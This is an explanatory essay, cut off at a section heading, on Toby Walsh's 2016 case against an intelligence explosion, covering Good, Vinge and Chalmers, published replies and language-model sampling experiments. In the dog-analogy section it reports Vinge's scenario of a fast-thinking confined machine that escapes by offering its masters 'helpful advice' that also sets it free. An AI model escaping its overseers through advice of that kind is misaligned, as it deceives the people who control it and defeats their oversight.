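# Toby Walsh's 2016 arguments that the technological singularity may never happen

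## The 2016 paper and the claim it disputes

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which a machine becomes able to redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows so fast that it soon far exceeds human intelligence. Some people hope for this event, and others fear it will end the human race. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), a professor of artificial intelligence in Sydney, gives six reasons to doubt that it will happen. He accepts that machines will one day surpass people but disputes the idea that they will do so through runaway growth in intelligence.

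Walsh is Laureate Fellow and Scientia Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of New South Wales, according to *Toby Walsh*, his author page at the Swiss business school IMD. At the time of the paper he also worked at Data61, an Australian research centre for information technology. He observed that the singularity had been debated more outside mainstream AI research than within it, partly because many of its proponents were outsiders and partly because it had become associated with life extension and transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology. He regretted this because he considered the underlying question serious.

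### From a workshop talk to a book

The paper began as a talk, then titled "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen", on 13 February 2016 in Phoenix, Arizona, at a workshop on AI, ethics and society held alongside AAAI-16, a large annual AI conference. Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, reported on it for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and thought it perhaps the most contested talk of the day. Audience members disagreed aloud during and after the talk. The physicist Max Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that Walsh's claim that a singularity might not happen was consistent with the audience's claim that it might.

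A week later, on 20 February, Walsh posted the written version on the preprint server arXiv. Yampolskiy (2017), a computer scientist who had also spoken at the workshop, gives this date in his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*. PhilArchive, an index of philosophical work, lists the journal version in *AI Magazine*, volume 38, in 2017. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* changed little for the magazine, where it has a short abstract and lacks a sentence claiming that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities.

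Walsh returned to the subject in *2062: The World that AI Made*, a book for general readers that his university announced in August 2018 in *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018). In an excerpt on the Indian news site Scroll.in, he repeats three of the original arguments and promises new ones, and the reviewer at Mal Warwick on Books counted ten reasons in all. In the book Walsh disputes a slightly different claim, that the singularity is inevitable, which he attributes mostly to futurists and philosophers. He is less consistent in the 2016 paper, where he speaks of strong arguments against the "possibility" of a singularity, then calls it "improbable", and concludes that we "might never" witness one.

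These claims differ greatly in strength. One plausible obstacle is enough to show that something is not inevitable. Showing that it is improbable requires likely obstacles, and showing that it is impossible requires at least one certain obstacle. Tegmark's joke worked because the title of the talk committed Walsh only to the weakest of the three claims.

### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, which Ulam recalled in 1958. They had discussed accelerating technology and an approaching point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former wartime codebreaker, published the argument that Walsh disputes.

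Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design machines better than itself. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. Walsh's quotation stops there. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes more of the passage, including Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, and in the passages collected on organism.earth he says that humanity's survival depends on building it early.

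Good's argument has a gap, despite the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better machine, the improvement may be small, the next one may be smaller, and the work may not get quicker. Good needs to assume something like what the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010 called the proportionality thesis: that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Much of Walsh's case consists of reasons to doubt this.

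Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its present name and did much to popularize it. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Once superhuman intelligence drove progress, he expected it to create even greater intelligence in even less time. Vinge was not quite consistent about which part was essential, since he first calls superhuman intelligence the "essence" of the singularity but later says the essence is the "intellectual runaway".

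Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term and used it more broadly. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 2005 definition of a period of technological change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. He expects it around 2045. According to Penguin's summary of his later book, people will by then connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold.

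### Walsh's definition and his two quibbles

Walsh uses the narrowest version of the idea. He defines the singularity as the point at which we build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, and at which its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. An AI far more intelligent than any human would not qualify if human engineers built it over a century of steady work, and neither would people with enhanced brains. Walsh can therefore accept much of what Vinge predicted while denying that it amounts to a singularity.

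He then raises two points that he calls mathematical quibbles, though both turn out to matter.

The technological singularity is usually not a singularity in the mathematical sense. A function has a singularity where its value stops being finite or well defined. Walsh gives the example of 1/(1 − t), which has a singularity at t = 1, and contrasts it with 2<sup>t</sup>, which has none.

| t | 1/(1 − t) | 2<sup>t</sup> |
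|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.414 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.866 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.986 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.999 |
| 1 | no finite value | 2 |

The function 2<sup>t</sup> grows exponentially, by a constant factor in each equal period. It reaches 1,024 at t = 10 and a 31-digit number at t = 100, but its value and slope are finite at every t. The function 1/(1 − t) grows hyperbolically. Its slope is 100 at t = 0.9 and 10,000 at t = 0.99, and the function is undefined at t = 1. The two behave differently because an exponential function's rate of increase is proportional to its current value, while the rate for 1/(1 − t) equals the square of its current value.

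Good's story can produce either exponential or hyperbolic growth. Suppose every machine designs a successor twice as intelligent as itself. If each redesign takes a year, intelligence after t years is 2<sup>t</sup> times the starting level, which is exponential growth. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, intelligence reaches 2 times the starting level after one year, 4 times after a year and a half, and 8 times after a year and three quarters. The endless series of redesigns takes only two years in total. These points lie on the curve 2/(2 − t), which is hyperbolic. Vinge's "still-shorter time scale" fits the second case better than the first, although he calls the result "exponential runaway". No physical process can follow a hyperbolic curve to infinity, so a forecast of hyperbolic growth is a forecast that growth will become extremely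 fast before something interrupts it.

Walsh notes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth. Exponential growth has no special date, because the curve looks the same from every point along it. Its speed depends entirely on the doubling time. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is ten weeks if intelligence doubles every week and two centuries if it doubles every twenty years. Both are exponential, but only the first resembles what Good and Vinge had in mind. Walsh's definition therefore depends at least as much on "quickly" as on "exponentially".

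Walsh's second quibble is that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. If a machine scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years, its score doubles annually. On a scale that uses the base-2 logarithm of that score, the same results become 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth of one point a year. Length and weight have natural units that would settle which scale to use, but intelligence has none that everyone accepts.

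A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, but it does not do the same for hyperbolic growth. The logarithm of 1/(1 − t) still goes to infinity at t = 1, though more slowly. Another scale does flatten this curve. If a machine's score is 1 minus the reciprocal of its intelligence, 1/(1 − t) becomes t. A suitable choice of scale can make any steadily rising curve look dull or dramatic. Walsh does not try to resolve this problem. He assumes that intelligence is a measurable property and that the singularity means exponential growth on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". The assumption is generous to his opponents, since nobody had such a scale. It also leaves his denial without a definite test, because two observers using different reasonable scales could look at the same record and disagree about whether a singularity had taken place.

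### What Walsh concedes

Walsh conceded more than his paper's title suggests. He expected superhuman AI within a few decades, and said that many of his colleagues did too. He granted that exponential growth in AI is not a wild idea, since computing has depended on exponential trends: the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1975, and the number of computations per unit of energy about every 19 months since the 1950s. He also allowed that improvement may take off past some level of intelligence, and objected only that there is no reason to think that level is the human one.

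Walsh goes further in the opening chapter of *2062* (2019, German edition), where he predicts that a digital successor, *Homo digitalis*, will replace *Homo sapiens*. One of his reasons is that machines can pass on what they learn by copying code. When one Tesla has learned to avoid a runaway shopping trolley, every other Tesla can soon do the same, whereas each child has to learn to ride a bicycle from scratch. He expects us to be surprised by how fast *Homo digitalis* spreads. This forecast of rapid and radical change is consistent with his rejection of the singularity, because sharing skills quickly among many machines is different from each machine designing a cleverer one.

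Three claims about AI are easily confused. The first is that it will undergo runaway growth, which is how Walsh defines the singularity. The second is that it will become superhuman, meaning that it will outperform the best humans across most intellectual work, however it came about. The third is that it is dangerous. Runaway growth would produce superhuman AI, but so could decades of laborious programming, which is how Walsh thought it might arrive. Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question, and Walsh ended his talk with worries about weapons and jobs. Stephen Hawking's warning of December 2014, which Walsh quotes, combines all three claims: full AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, humans could not compete, and the human race might end. An argument against runaway growth weakens that warning but doesn't refute the other two claims.

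Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose 2022 book cites Walsh according to PhilArchive, go further than he does. They hold that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Walsh mentions objections of that kind, including the nine that Alan Turing considered in his paper on machine intelligence, but sets them aside. His six arguments are meant to hold even if AI succeeds.

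### The six arguments

| Walsh's name for it | The argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Fast thinking dog | Making a mind run faster does not by itself make it more intelligent. | An analogy, adapted from Vinge |
| Anthropocentric | Nothing marks out human intelligence as the level beyond which improvement must take off. | Analysis of the concept of a tipping point |
| Meta-intelligence | Being able to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability at it, and AI systems had shown only the former. | A distinction, backed by the record of AI systems up to 2016 |
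| Diminishing returns | Each improvement may be smaller than the last, so that even endless improvement adds up to a limited gain. | Models of growth and the history of AI research |
| Limits of intelligence | Physical laws, and perhaps regularities in complex systems, put a ceiling on any thinking machine. | Physics, with an analogy from primate social groups |
| Computational complexity | Some problems remain out of reach however fast computers become. | The theory of computation |

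The six arguments address different parts of Good's argument. If returns diminish steeply enough, runaway growth in intelligence never starts. A ceiling on intelligence only guarantees that such growth must eventually stop, and Walsh admits that the ceiling for machines is probably well above the one for human brains. The six also partly overlap, since he suggests that computational complexity may be one of the limits covered by the limits argument. He singles out the meta-intelligence argument as one of the strongest.

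### Two published replies

Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, had a particular reason to reply, because in February 2015, almost exactly a year before Walsh's paper, he had posted a paper on self-improving software that raised nearly the same objections. In his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, published in the journal *Information* in 2018, he sets passages from the older paper beside each of Walsh's six headings and then criticises both. He thanks Walsh in the acknowledgements for encouraging and supporting the work.

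Yampolskiy describes the overlap between the two papers as a successful replication that lends weight to their shared conclusions. "Replication" is too strong a word, because neither author ran an experiment. Both also drew on some of the same literature, including Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, so their similar objections are not very surprising. Yampolskiy concludes that Walsh's arguments may be weaker than they first appear. He agrees with Walsh that a singularity may or may not happen, but leans towards thinking it will. Like Walsh, he considers meta-intelligence probably the strongest of the objections.

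The other reply takes up about a page of *AGI Safety Literature Review*, in which Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) survey research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. They present Walsh as arguing that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable", and they treat his quibble about measurement as a separate argument. They group four of his six arguments, including meta-intelligence, into a single entry in their list. They judge the arguments "far from conclusive" and give counterarguments on the dog, the tipping point and the limits of intelligence. For the rest they refer the reader to Yampolskiy, so their verdict has the least support on meta-intelligence, the objection that both Walsh and Yampolskiy rate so highly.

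"Far from inevitable" and "far from conclusive" are compatible claims. Everitt and colleagues conclude that it is a "distinct possibility" that AI will arrive within decades and quickly overtake human intelligence, and Walsh could accept that without giving up the claim in his title. Walsh and his critics disagree about how likely a runaway is, but none of the three papers estimates the probability.

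## The analogy of the dog that thinks faster

Electronic circuits run much faster than neurons, and for decades they kept getting faster. Some proponents of the singularity therefore expect machines to overtake people through speed. Walsh replies that speed alone does not bring intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

In support, Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Only that sentence of the quotation concerns speed. In the rest, Pinker warns about forecasting in general, recalling childhood fantasies such as domed cities and jet-pack commuting that never arrived.

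Walsh accepts that faster computers had helped AI by letting systems learn sooner and from more data. But he argues that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. In the fuller version of the analogy in *2062*, excerpted on Scroll.in, he writes that a dog has no complex language, so it could not talk to its owner or compose a sonnet however fast its brain ran. It would still dream of chasing squirrels and sticks, only more quickly. People, by contrast, spend years training their intuitions and learning to apply ideas from old situations to new ones.

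Extra speed does not give a mind the capacity for language, but it can let the mind gain more experience in a year, provided that the world, or a simulation of it, responds quickly enough. Walsh's point about years of training is therefore weaker for a machine than for a person.

### What Vinge used the dog for

Walsh adapted the dog analogy from Vinge's discussion of whether people could keep a superhuman machine confined. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. Vinge calls a human-level mind running this fast "weak superhumanity". He argues that "strong superhumanity" would take more than speed, and uses a dog to illustrate the point: "Would a thousand years of doggy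 living add up to any human insight?" He adds that the answer might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" before being run at high speed.

Walsh doesn't mention the rewiring, and he may never have read about it. The bracketed sentence is missing from a variant text of the essay, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*. Walsh cites the version printed in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, which Vinge described as slightly changed.

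The omission matters because Vinge's example varies both wiring and speed, while Walsh's varies only speed. Walsh's own definition of the singularity involves a machine redesigning itself, which is a kind of rewiring, but his dog never does this. The analogy therefore counts against the view that faster hardware is enough, but it does not answer Good's argument, in which each machine designs a better one. Vinge also thought that weak superhumanity could be dangerous, since the prisoner in his example escapes with only the advantage of speed.

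Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates the two ideas more precisely. In a "speed explosion", human-level machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. Chalmers points out that this and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, and he assumes, as Walsh does, that increasing speed alone does not increase intelligence. He also agrees with Walsh that hardware trends are a poor guide to when AI will arrive, because he considers software the main bottleneck.

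Speed still matters a great deal when it is combined with gains in intelligence. Suppose that each redesign takes two years of the designer's thinking time and produces a successor 10% more intelligent. At constant speed, ten redesigns take 20 years and multiply intelligence by about 2.6. If each successor also runs twice as fast as its designer, the same ten redesigns take just under four years. Both cases produce the same gain in intelligence, which comes entirely from the redesigns.

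The same distinction came up in a 1997 exchange on an email list, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a sped-up human or dog brain would be a superintelligence. In *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), he proposed training twenty poodles to carry out the basic steps of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can perform any computation given enough time and memory. The dogs would respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, and a majority vote would overrule any dog that got bored and made mistakes. If the group were copied onto an enormous computer and given the right program, it would perform feats of genius.

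Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered that speeding up a mind increases the number of problems it solves in a given time, but not the quality of its solutions. An uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia, and any intelligence in the kennel would belong to the system as a whole. Bostrom agreed and admitted that the original message was rather silly. The example is still useful because the program supplies everything the dogs lack. Chalmers later made a related point in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he says that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, yet their intelligence differs enormously.

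### The published replies

Yampolskiy objects that nobody has run the experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and longer training has helped people with learning disabilities whom others had given up on. A dog with thousands of years of lessons might therefore learn to play decent chess. But this changes the thought experiment by giving the dog a patient teacher who already knows chess, whereas Walsh's dog thinks faster on its own. Extra time also does not enlarge a dog's memory.

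Yampolskiy anticipates the reply that a dog lacks the brain structures for language. He cites research on people who have near-normal abilities despite missing most of their brain, and on recovery from severe brain damage, as signs that brain structures are quite general. But these cases involve brains that had developed as human brains do. They are evidence that human abilities can survive a large loss of tissue, but they fall short of showing that a dog's brain could acquire abilities that no dog has had.

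He also offers an analogy from computing. Intel's 286 processor, a chip from the 1980s, is too slow for live speech recognition, but could do it if it ran faster. Speed helps in this case because live recognition has a deadline, and a slow chip with the right program produces the right transcript too late. A faster chip without that program would still produce nothing useful. Similarly, Yampolskiy remarks that IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher, but it would gain marks only on questions it could have answered with more time.

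Everitt and colleagues reply that an AI might quickly surpass people in the quality of its thinking, through better mental representations. They cite Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), which draws on research into human expertise. On this account, an expert's skill consists largely of mental structures that let them recognise a situation and predict what will happen next. Novices often do badly even when they deliberate carefully, because they do not know which facts matter.

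Sotala's main example is a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement nobody had known about. A novice who thought ten times faster would still not have known what to expect from a kitchen fire.

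This research supports Walsh's premise more than it counters it, since it explains why speed is a poor substitute for knowing what to look for. Sotala adds that machines need not rely on speed. Sotala's earlier survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists faster hardware and the design of new mental modules as separate advantages, much as Vinge separated speed from rewiring. Sotala also stresses that practice builds skill only where feedback is good. Chess masters and weather forecasters get good feedback and become real experts, while stockbrokers and parole officers mostly do not. A faster mind would therefore learn faster only if its feedback also arrived faster.

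### Many attempts at one problem

A simple model shows when extra thinking time helps. It treats the time as k independent attempts at a problem, each with the same probability p of success. The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
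|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| One in a billion | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mind that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fairly reliably succeed at least once if it makes a few hundred. Walsh's dog is in the bottom row, where the probability of success is zero and more attempts don't help. In the row above, failure is still almost certain after a millionfold speed-up, so a probability that small is practically the same as zero.

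The model treats attempts as independent, although a real thinker may repeat a mistake or learn from it. It also leaves out the need to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A computer can check a formal proof or run tests on a program, but for many questions recognising the right answer is a separate skill.

### Experiments with language models

Yampolskiy wrote that the dog argument would remain speculation until someone could experiment on an accurate simulation of a dog. Researchers can run a rough version of that experiment on language models by giving an unchanged model more computation per question.

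*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models whose weights are publicly available. The models used typed commands to do computer tasks such as repairing software or managing a service. Each model made 32 independent attempts at each task, and automatic tests graded them. On the easier of two benchmarks, a single attempt succeeded 55.1% of the time for Tmax-9B and 72.8% for GLM-5.2. With 32 attempts, Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once, well above GLM-5.2's single-attempt score, but GLM-5.2 reached 92.0% with the same number of attempts. On the harder benchmark, Tmax-9B rose from 31.5% with one attempt to 61.8% with 32, about level with one attempt by GLM-5.2 (62.3%).

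In these figures, a task counts as solved if any attempt passed, which assumes a perfect judge. Suvarna and colleagues also asked each model to pick the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B.

| Who picks the attempt | Success on the easier benchmark | Success on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
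| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| A perfect judge | 85.0% | 56.2% |

Extra attempts help a mind much less when it cannot tell which of them worked. When Qwen3.5-9B judged its own work, it captured only 28% of the possible gain on the easier benchmark. On one task, it succeeded in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 as successes.

The bottom row of the table also shows that success is spread unevenly across tasks. If Qwen3.5-9B had a 21.6% chance on every task in the harder benchmark, 32 attempts would solve more than 99.9% of them. The actual figure was 56.2%, so the average combines tasks the model often solves with many it almost never does. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) found the same pattern on problems with two linked parts. Across eight models, average success rose from 8.2% with one attempt to only 33.3% with the most attempts tried (128 for all but one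 model).

It is hard to establish whether any of those problems are truly in the dog's row. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at one task that GLM-5.2 solved 26 times, but a model with a 9% chance of success per attempt would also fail 32 times in a row about one time in twenty. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) notes that with n samples, any success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero, so the study drew at least 16,384 samples per problem.

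Reasoning models provide another test. Developers make them by having a base model attempt problems with checkable answers and using reinforcement learning to make the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The reasoning models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

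Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In these cases training worked much like extra speed, because the model needed fewer attempts to reach answers it could already reach.

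In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), by contrast, trained models solved logic puzzles that their base models could not, and on a mathematics competition the larger trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. Such comparisons are sensitive to sampling settings, according to the study. The claim that reinforcement learning never enables a model to solve new problems is therefore too strong, although plain versions of the method often fail to do so.

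In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identify a reason for the failures. If every attempt at a problem fails, as happens at p = 0, every attempt earns zero reward and the training algorithm has no success to reinforce. They therefore had a teacher model write worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the student model could solve. They trained the student on these solutions before returning to reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning let it solve problems it could not solve before.

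This is close to Vinge's rewired dog, whose mind is first changed and then given more time. But the change came from outside, so these experiments do not show that a mind could rewire itself. They also probably understate the value of longer thought, because independent attempts cannot build on one another as a person's successive ideas can.

### A human-level mind at high speed

Walsh's conclusion holds for a subhuman mind that lacks an ability the task requires, but not for a machine as capable as a competent AI researcher. People already do AI research, so such a machine's probability of success at much of it is well above zero. If it ran a hundred times faster, it would do a century of thinking in a year. Chalmers would not count the added speed as an increase in intelligence, but it could still shorten the time to the next design.

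Everitt and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human brain would begin at the human level, so a dog is the wrong comparison. Chalmers gives the underlying argument that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation that behaved like a brain would be an AI. In his reply to critics, he guessed that researchers would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100, and allowed up to two more centuries for the rest. The objection to the dog comparison does not depend on emulation, though, since any AI at the human level could run faster on faster hardware.

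Human-level minds have limits of their own. In a message quoted by Hara Ra (1997) in the poodle discussion, Hal Finney argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. If he is right, speed would not turn an average researcher into Einstein. This matters for an intelligence explosion if AI progress depends on rare insights, because a fast but ordinary researcher might stall. Such a researcher could still get a long way if progress consists mostly of modest steps that many people could have found.

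More capable minds may also get more out of extra time. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that success on a set of programming problems rose more steeply with repeated attempts, on a logarithmic scale, for models trained with more computation. Suvarna and colleagues' small models gained more percentage points than GLM-5.2, but they also had more room to improve. Even a very capable mind would have to wait for some of its feedback, such as the results of a month-long experiment, however fast it thinks.

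## The conceptual argument that human intelligence is no tipping point

Good's intelligence explosion begins when a machine surpasses people at designing machines. Walsh asks why improvement should take off at the human level rather than at some other level, and he calls the assumption that it will "anthropocentric". His example is Bostrom's 2002 prediction that human-level AI will quickly lead to greater-than-human AI, after only a brief period in which people and machines are roughly matched. Walsh raises three objections to such claims.

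Walsh sees no reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point. He expects AI to show that it is nothing special, just as Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the earth and Darwin showed that we differ little from the apes.

Walsh also objects that "human level" is vague. Intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to humans, and people vary so much that he would rather describe human intelligence as a probability distribution than a point. It is unclear whether a machine must surpass the average person or the smartest person who ever lived. In the excerpt from *2062* on Scroll.in, he adds that human intelligence does not fit on a single linear scale.

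Walsh's remaining objection is that proponents argue in a circle. They say humans are special because no other creature can design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes we are clever enough to design a machine that is itself clever enough to start a singularity. We may be unable to build superhuman AI, and any we do build may be unable to improve on itself.

In *2062* Walsh also argues that a tipping point, if there is one, is at or above the human level. If it were lower, he reasons, we could probably simulate a machine at that level today, use the simulation to build a smarter one, and so begin the process. If it is far above the human level, we may not be smart enough to build a machine that reaches it.

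This inference is not secure, because people need a design for a machine before they can simulate it, and a self-improving machine of modest intelligence might be possible even though nobody has found the design. Chalmers and Yampolskiy both leave that possibility open. Walsh's reasoning also partly supports his opponents. He locates the threshold by asking what human designers could do, so the human level matters in his own argument because humans design the machines.

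### Chalmers's version of the argument

Bostrom's passage is a bare prediction. Chalmers gave the most careful version of the argument behind it in 2010, using three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

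1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows a much slower process than the one Walsh disputes. He also sets aside what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of interest in building the next system, or a deliberate effort to prevent it.

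Chalmers supports the first premise with arguments from brain emulation and evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, he argues, so designers with foresight should be able to do the same much faster. In his later reply to critics, he gave the evolution argument only a secondary role, because intelligence may have evolved through extraordinary luck, and without that luck no one would exist to consider the question.

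The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. If AI first arrives by emulation, Chalmers expects the emulated brains to help find an extendible method.

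Chalmers argued that the method needs only a small extension, because his second premise covers only the step from human-level AI to AI+. He was answering the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had objected that no method can be extended without limit. The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, which may fail if returns diminish.

Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". Let G be a more specific ability, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that x can create in another system. A takeoff requires that G′(us) > G(us), meaning that people can create a better programmer than themselves. Let δ be the ratio of the first such system's ability to ours. If every gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in G′, then each generation can be at least δ times as able as the last, and generation n at least δ<sup>n</sup> times as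 able as we are. With gains of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Other abilities improve with programming only if they are correlated with it, and Chalmers considers the strength of that correlation an open question.

### Where Walsh's objections apply

| Walsh's objection | Part of Chalmers's argument affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are not special | None | Lends some support to premise 2 |
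| "Human level" is vague | The definitions of AI and AI+ | Chalmers can avoid it by using a specific ability |
| We may be unable to build superhuman AI | Premises 1 and 2 | Open in 2010, and a matter of evidence |
| Superhuman AI may be unable to improve on itself | Premise 3 | Open, and dependent on returns |

Chalmers can agree with Walsh that humans are not special. His argument mentions humans because they design the first system. The lesson of Copernicus even favours the second premise, since it would be an odd coincidence if methods of building minds stopped working just at the level of the species using them. Chalmers similarly says it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence.

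Darwin's lesson is also less clear than Walsh suggests. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that chimpanzees have almost the same genes as people but number only about 100,000, roughly as many as the human babies born in eight hours. Neanderthals had larger brains than ours, yet their technology barely changed for 100,000 years. Hall infers that our ancestors crossed a mental threshold. If so, a small biological difference near the human level had large effects. But crossing that threshold let people accumulate technology, and designing better minds may take more than the ability to do that.

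Chalmers specifies which human a machine must match or surpass, defining AI as matching the average person and AI+ as exceeding the most intelligent. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, Bostrom later set his "human baseline" at the abilities of a representative human. The objection that intelligence has no single scale is more serious, but it has little force against the version of the singularity argument that uses programming ability. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had raised a related worry, that the human point of view will distort any measure people devise. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

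The charge of circularity is fair to Bostrom's passage as Walsh quotes it, because the passage contains no argument. It is less fair to Chalmers, who does not simply assume his conclusion. He gives separate reasons for each premise and lists "failure of takeoff" among the possible obstacles, meaning that people may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He thinks the arguments for the first two premises give some reason to believe that we can, at least for abilities such as programming, though Walsh may doubt those reasons.

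### Human-level largeness

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage et al., 2017), released on 1 April, offers seven mock proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. Tegmark, who had joked about the title of Walsh's talk a year earlier, was one of the nine authors. They do not cite Walsh, but their second proof closely resembles his complaint about vagueness. They ask whether a machine reaches "human-level largeness" when it matches the average person's height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. People also vary on all these measures. Since nobody can say which one counts, they conclude that predictions of larger-than-human machines are meaningless. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

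The joke works because a cargo ship is larger than a person by every reasonable measure. Things can lie clearly beyond a vague boundary, so the vagueness of "human level" does not make superhuman AI impossible or meaningless. Walsh never claimed that it did, and he expected superhuman AI within decades.

Walsh used vagueness against a different claim, that something dramatic happens when machines cross the boundary of human intelligence. If somebody predicted that machines would start growing rapidly once they reached human size, it would be reasonable to ask which measure of size they meant and why it mattered. The parody does not address that question. But vagueness doesn't prove Walsh right, because a real threshold can depend on several things at once. For example, the mass of uranium needed for a chain reaction varies with its shape and purity, but a large enough lump of the right kind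 will still explode.

### Replies that try to make humans special

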